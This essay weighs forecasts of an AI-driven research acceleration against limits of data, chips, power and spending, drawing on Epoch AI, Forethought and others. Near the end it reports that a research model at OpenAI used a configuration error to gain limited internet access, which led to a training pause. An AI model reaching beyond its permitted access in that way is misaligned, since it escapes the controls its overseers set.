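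But the threshold could be too high. It rests on the estimate that efficiency triples each year, which is disputed. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's essay on software progress suggests, the same formula would give a threshold of about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for small training runs, the threshold would be over 40%. The calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, and two of the paper's authors describe the calculation in METR's note as very loose and a first draft. They expect the benefit per point to rise as models improve, since early models gave researchers almost no help and recent ones give a lot.

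Progress can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose that two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that part's compute to zero, the total falls by half and then stays there until someone improves the other part. The acceleration might also remain narrow, with AI systems becoming excellent at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making code faster, but improving much less at work that takes months to judge.

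### Could a shortage of data break the loop?

Forethought argues that missing data would slow the loop but not stop it. Its essay covers four shortages, which would appear at different times.

AI systems have to learn how to do research before they can take it over, and Forethought accepts that the lack of records of how experts choose their questions could cause a significant delay. If skills from reinforcement learning continue to carry over poorly to other tasks, developers may need recordings or training environments for most parts of AI research. But developers do this research themselves, so when a model fails at a research task, they can study the failure, write demonstrations and build a suitable grader.

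Once AI systems reach the level of the best people, they have no human examples left to copy. They then have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model on the result. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. That reasoning depends on good graders, and the audits of benchmarks found that even experts often write faulty graders.

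New inventions also create a shortage of training data. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, as well as the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invented a replacement, none of that material would exist for the new design, so the next model might be worse at research with the new method than its predecessor was with the old one. A few papers written by AI wouldn't solve the problem, since models need far more examples than people do. The developer would have to generate many varied examples or find a way for models to learn from fewer. Forethought calls this burden a "paradigm tax".

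The essay's main argument is that progress would keep accelerating despite these handicaps. Suppose that without a data shortage, AI systems would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to get far beyond it. If the shortage makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. Progress is slower, but the second step is still much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

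The arithmetic is right if the handicap stays the same. In this example, the handicap would have to more than quadruple from the first step to the second before the second took as long. But the example assumes an extremely strong acceleration. With F at 1.2, each doubling is only about 13% shorter than the last, and a handicap that grew by 15% per step would cancel the acceleration.

The shortage of training material for new methods could become a larger or smaller problem over time. It could grow because later methods might have so little in common with the Transformer that the old tutorials no longer help. It could shrink because AI systems would get practice at writing the material, and more sample-efficient models would need less of it. Forethought expects the problem to disappear once models learn well from few examples. A reader who commented on the essay doubts that the acceleration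 could start before then, because a researcher in a fast-changing field has to develop good judgement from little experience. If that is right, the shortage would delay the start of the acceleration as well as its early steps.

After a burst of progress inside AI companies, AI systems would still lack data about most other jobs. Forethought expects them to learn as efficiently as people by then, so a few months of recordings would be enough, but companies might refuse to share their data with an AI developer that also serves their competitors. Its example is a sandwich industry in which three companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two did, it would earn $5, and the holdout could claim $4 of that because its data had become scarce. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would earn more by holding out. Forethought thinks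 that exclusive agreements, under which a company's data trains only its own AI system, would usually solve this problem, and that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year. That part of the forecast depends on employees, customers and courts accepting these changes.

### Could a shortage of chips?

Forethought considers a lack of compute a more serious threat than a lack of data. Researchers can reuse the same text in a thousand experiments, but each experiment needs its own chip time. OpenAI also lists compute among the factors limiting its research, and expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

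OpenAI's researchers seem to already have more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. In August, new security rules restricted work on the Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity in the same week. If the researchers had been short of ideas rather than chips, more of that capacity would have gone unused.

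Some improvements also work only in large training runs, as the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs showed. Forethought suggests efficiency might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve the return to research and raise the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation from 15% to about 31% per capability point. Unlike a fixed delay at each step, it could turn an acceleration into a slowdown, and Forethought says it could "very plausibly" block an intelligence explosion.

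One reply is that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run three times as many experiments at that level. This helps if small models are enough to test new ideas, but if researchers have to test each idea on models nearly as large as the next product, bigger products will use up the compute saved. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow.

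Another reply is that AI progress can pay for more chips. A better model brings in more revenue, which the developer spends on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition. It could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop alone were too weak, but they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop. An AI system can rewrite a training program in an afternoon, while a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. Local opposition also helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

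## How have forecasts that a limit would stop progress turned out?

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be feasible in 2030. It calculated a separate ceiling for each of four possible limits, with two versions of the one for power:

| Limit | What Epoch AI assumed for 2030 | Largest feasible run |
|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
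| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens, including pictures and sound | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | Batches that grow with the size of the network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

A training run has to stay within every limit at once, so the lowest limit sets its maximum size. Epoch AI estimated that maximum at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and expected electrical power to run short first.

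The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by then. If the leading company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 gigawatts, which is enough. The central estimate for chips allowed a larger run, of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

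Text alone would have been a tighter limit than power. The indexed web held about 30 times as much text as the largest training set of 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who used all of it could also train a network 30 times as large, which takes 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With compute growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that amount in about five years. Epoch AI estimated a higher limit because it also counted pictures, video and sound.

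### How the assumptions look in late 2026

No known training run is close to even the lowest of these ceilings. The largest in Epoch AI's records, Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run would have to be 20 times larger to reach 10²⁸. Grok 4 was still ahead of the schedule set by fourfold annual growth. The largest run of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that rate would have led to 2 × 10²⁶ a year later, less than half of what Grok 4 used. Starting from Grok 4, growth of about three times a year would be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

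Chip production has also kept up. Epoch AI assumed that manufacturers would make 30 to 100% more AI chips each year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so the computing power they sell would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. It now measures growth of 2.5 times a year. But Epoch AI underestimated the shortage of wafers. In 2024, a year's output of H100 chips needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the relevant process, so Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit production instead. Both are scarce, but so are wafers, now that AI takes nearly 60% of the output of TSMC's N3 process.

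The power forecast is harder to judge. The largest sites are already approaching a gigawatt, the bottom of the range forecast for 2030. But the 2024 calculation assumed that training runs would become three times longer, and by 2025 they seemed to have settled at around two months, about as long as Llama 3.1 took. Without that increase, the calculation puts the power needed at about 17 gigawatts instead of 6, more than twice what Epoch AI expected the leading company to have.

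Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a training run of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 10 gigawatts, probably spread over several sites. Epoch AI found no physical limit that would clearly stop the trend before 2030. It now considered investment a key uncertainty, because the hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion. It also expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.6-fold growth it later measured for the year to mid-2026.

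### The date when text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known forecasts of when text would run short. In 2022 they predicted that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their 2024 revision gave a single range for all public human-written text, 2026 to 2032. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and papers, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm. Both findings meant that developers had more usable text.

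A year later, Epoch AI thought it plausible that developers would use up all public text before 2027. Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, they would have grown from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 150 trillion by now, but the published figures are much lower. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens in 2025, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion in 2026. Leading closed developers don't publish their figures, so some may have used far more.

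The 2022 forecast was right that good text would become scarce, since even the Olmo team repeated its best material. Progress continued because developers found other things to train on. For DeepSeek's R1 model, Epoch AI cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of tokens of generated training text. Villalobos and colleagues had allowed for this, warning of a slowdown only if developers found neither new sources of data nor much more efficient ways to learn from it.

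### Did scaling stall in late 2024?

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that AI companies were disappointed with their larger models. According to The Information, OpenAI employees found that its next model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Most of the evidence was internal tests and the impressions of anonymous staff, so outsiders couldn't check it.

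OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 26% higher on hard mathematics problems. Across many models, a tenfold increase in compute had recently raised scores on the same tests by 14% and 19%, so Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend. OpenAI's researchers may still have been disappointed if they had expected larger gains than the trend predicted.

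A model can follow the trend exactly and still seem like poor value. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Error is therefore proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, since (10⁶)^−0.05 is about 0.5, so using ten times as much compute reduces the error by only 11%.

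Overall progress did not stall. Epoch AI's capability index rose from about 143 in December 2024 to 167 in September 2026, or 24 points in 21 months. Epoch AI reports a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, which would have produced a rise of only about 10 points over the same period. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore probably account for more than half of the actual rise, although the two groups of models may differ in other ways.

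The people who spoke to reporters seem to have been at least partly right about pre-training. OpenAI changed course after GPT-4.5 and probably trained GPT-5 with less compute. But developers already had another way to make progress. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September 2024, two months before the reports. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that pre-training has also continued to contribute, along with reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents.

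Todd also compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Experienced forecasters, the public and AI researchers had mostly expected too little progress, as had Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Rising benchmark scores may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own work to estimate the length of task that its AI systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had implied. The data cover only four months at one company, and the length did still grow. But training on tasks with clear right answers could well improve benchmark scores more than it improves everyday work.

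### Forecasts of a slowdown still to come

Most forecasters now expect a slowdown, not a complete stop. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, bases its forecast mainly on money. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest training system was set to grow about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. Cheaper computing accounted for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and the rest came from higher spending. At that pace, a system costing about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. The author doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

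Once spending levels off, only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement remains. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Natural text would run short around the same time. Mixture-of-experts models need more text for each active parameter, perhaps 240 tokens instead of 20. At that ratio, the usual formula for training compute becomes

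training tokens = √(40 × compute)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over a collection of 100 trillion.

The essay also raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. It cites a study that gave models repeated attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If this pattern holds in longer training, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without extending what it can do, and slower progress in pre-training would eventually limit the gains from reinforcement learning too.

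One reader replied that better methods would keep coming for a while even without more chips, so a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would not obviously affect AI progress until around 2031 or 2032. Another expected computing power to keep growing by a factor of about 1.56 a year, partly because chip production would still expand, and also expected chipmakers' profit margins to shrink once investment slowed. The author answered that eliminating those margins would save less than three of the 22 years.

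Some of the essay's assumptions now look too pessimistic. If chip performance per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold a year, as it has recently, the 22 years would shrink to 19. Beam was still improving when its reinforcement learning ended, and investors have been willing to finance very large commitments. But spending on a single system can't grow 2.35-fold a year for long. At that rate, the system would cost about $55 trillion by 2035, nearly as much as Epoch AI's figure of $60 trillion for the yearly pay of all the world's workers.

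The lead-time argument in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also implies slower growth in compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how that would affect the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In their model, investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would take four times as long to double. A task length that had doubled every six months would double every two years. The model assumes that better software alone won't cause an acceleration, so it can't be used to determine whether AI research could make up for missing chips.

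In early 2026, Ord wrote in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that he expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them reason for longer, which has to be paid for every time someone uses the model. By his account, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. Scores on benchmarks that ignore cost could keep rising while such answers became too expensive for ordinary use. Ord also expects the gains to be concentrated in skills that software can check and that AI companies care about.

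One answer to Ord is that hardware is getting better at running agents with long texts. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate accounts for larger and faster memory, but it is theoretical, and in a test with Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half its calculated output. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. The GB300 has an estimated eight times the H200's capacity for this work, but its successor will have only about 2.2 times the GB300's.

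Cheaper reasoning may not end the shortage. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. High costs matter less for valuable work. A company might pay $100,000 for the solution to an important research problem, but few customers would pay that for help with a spreadsheet. Costs could slow the spread of AI more than the best results.

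### When a developer stops on purpose

These forecasts left out the possibility that a developer with enough chips, power and data would stop training because of safety problems. Epoch AI's 2025 report mentioned tight regulation, but not a company's own decision to pause.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. Its largest planned run was still on hold. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

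The two pauses add up to 25 days. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a delay of that length makes the largest run on any given date about 10% smaller than it would have been. A six-month pause would make it 55% smaller.
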